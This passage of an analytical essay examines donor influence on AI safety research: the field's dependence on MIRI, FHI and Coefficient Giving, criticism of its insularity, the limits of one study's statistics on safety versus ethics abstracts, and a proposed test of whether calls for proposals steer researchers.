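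Campos and Schiff report that MIRI and FHI, both dependent on a few donors, wrote most of the early influential articles on AI risk. Researchers and policymakers still use concepts that the two institutes emphasised, such as "alignment" and "corrigibility" (accepting correction from people). Campos and Schiff also relay the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that safety researchers avoided academia's problems by building their own intellectual ecosystem, but may also have missed out on some of its strengths.

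People inside the movement also worry about dependence on one funder. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, a forum post from July 2026, argues that several independent funders would hedge better against mistakes, and that talented people prefer a field without a "party line". Coefficient Giving itself wants other donors, partly because they could correct its "blind spots". A funder this dominant can shape a field without giving instructions, because applicants learn what it likes.

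Silva and Oduro's findings on content also concern the direction of research, but some are weaker evidence than they seem. They found that 11% of safety abstracts mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Much of that gap follows from their definitions, because they classed a paper as ethics if its main focus was harm to people and groups. Their finding that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics does not depend on those definitions. However, machine-learning researchers generally like automated metrics, so the preference may have come from the discipline rather than from donors.

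Donors' control over the field's direction also seems to have weakened as the field grew, since two topics they favoured, agent foundations and AI control, make up very little of the recent conference literature. A fair test of donors' present influence would be whether, after each call for proposals, researchers who never applied moved towards the topics it included more than towards similar topics it left out.
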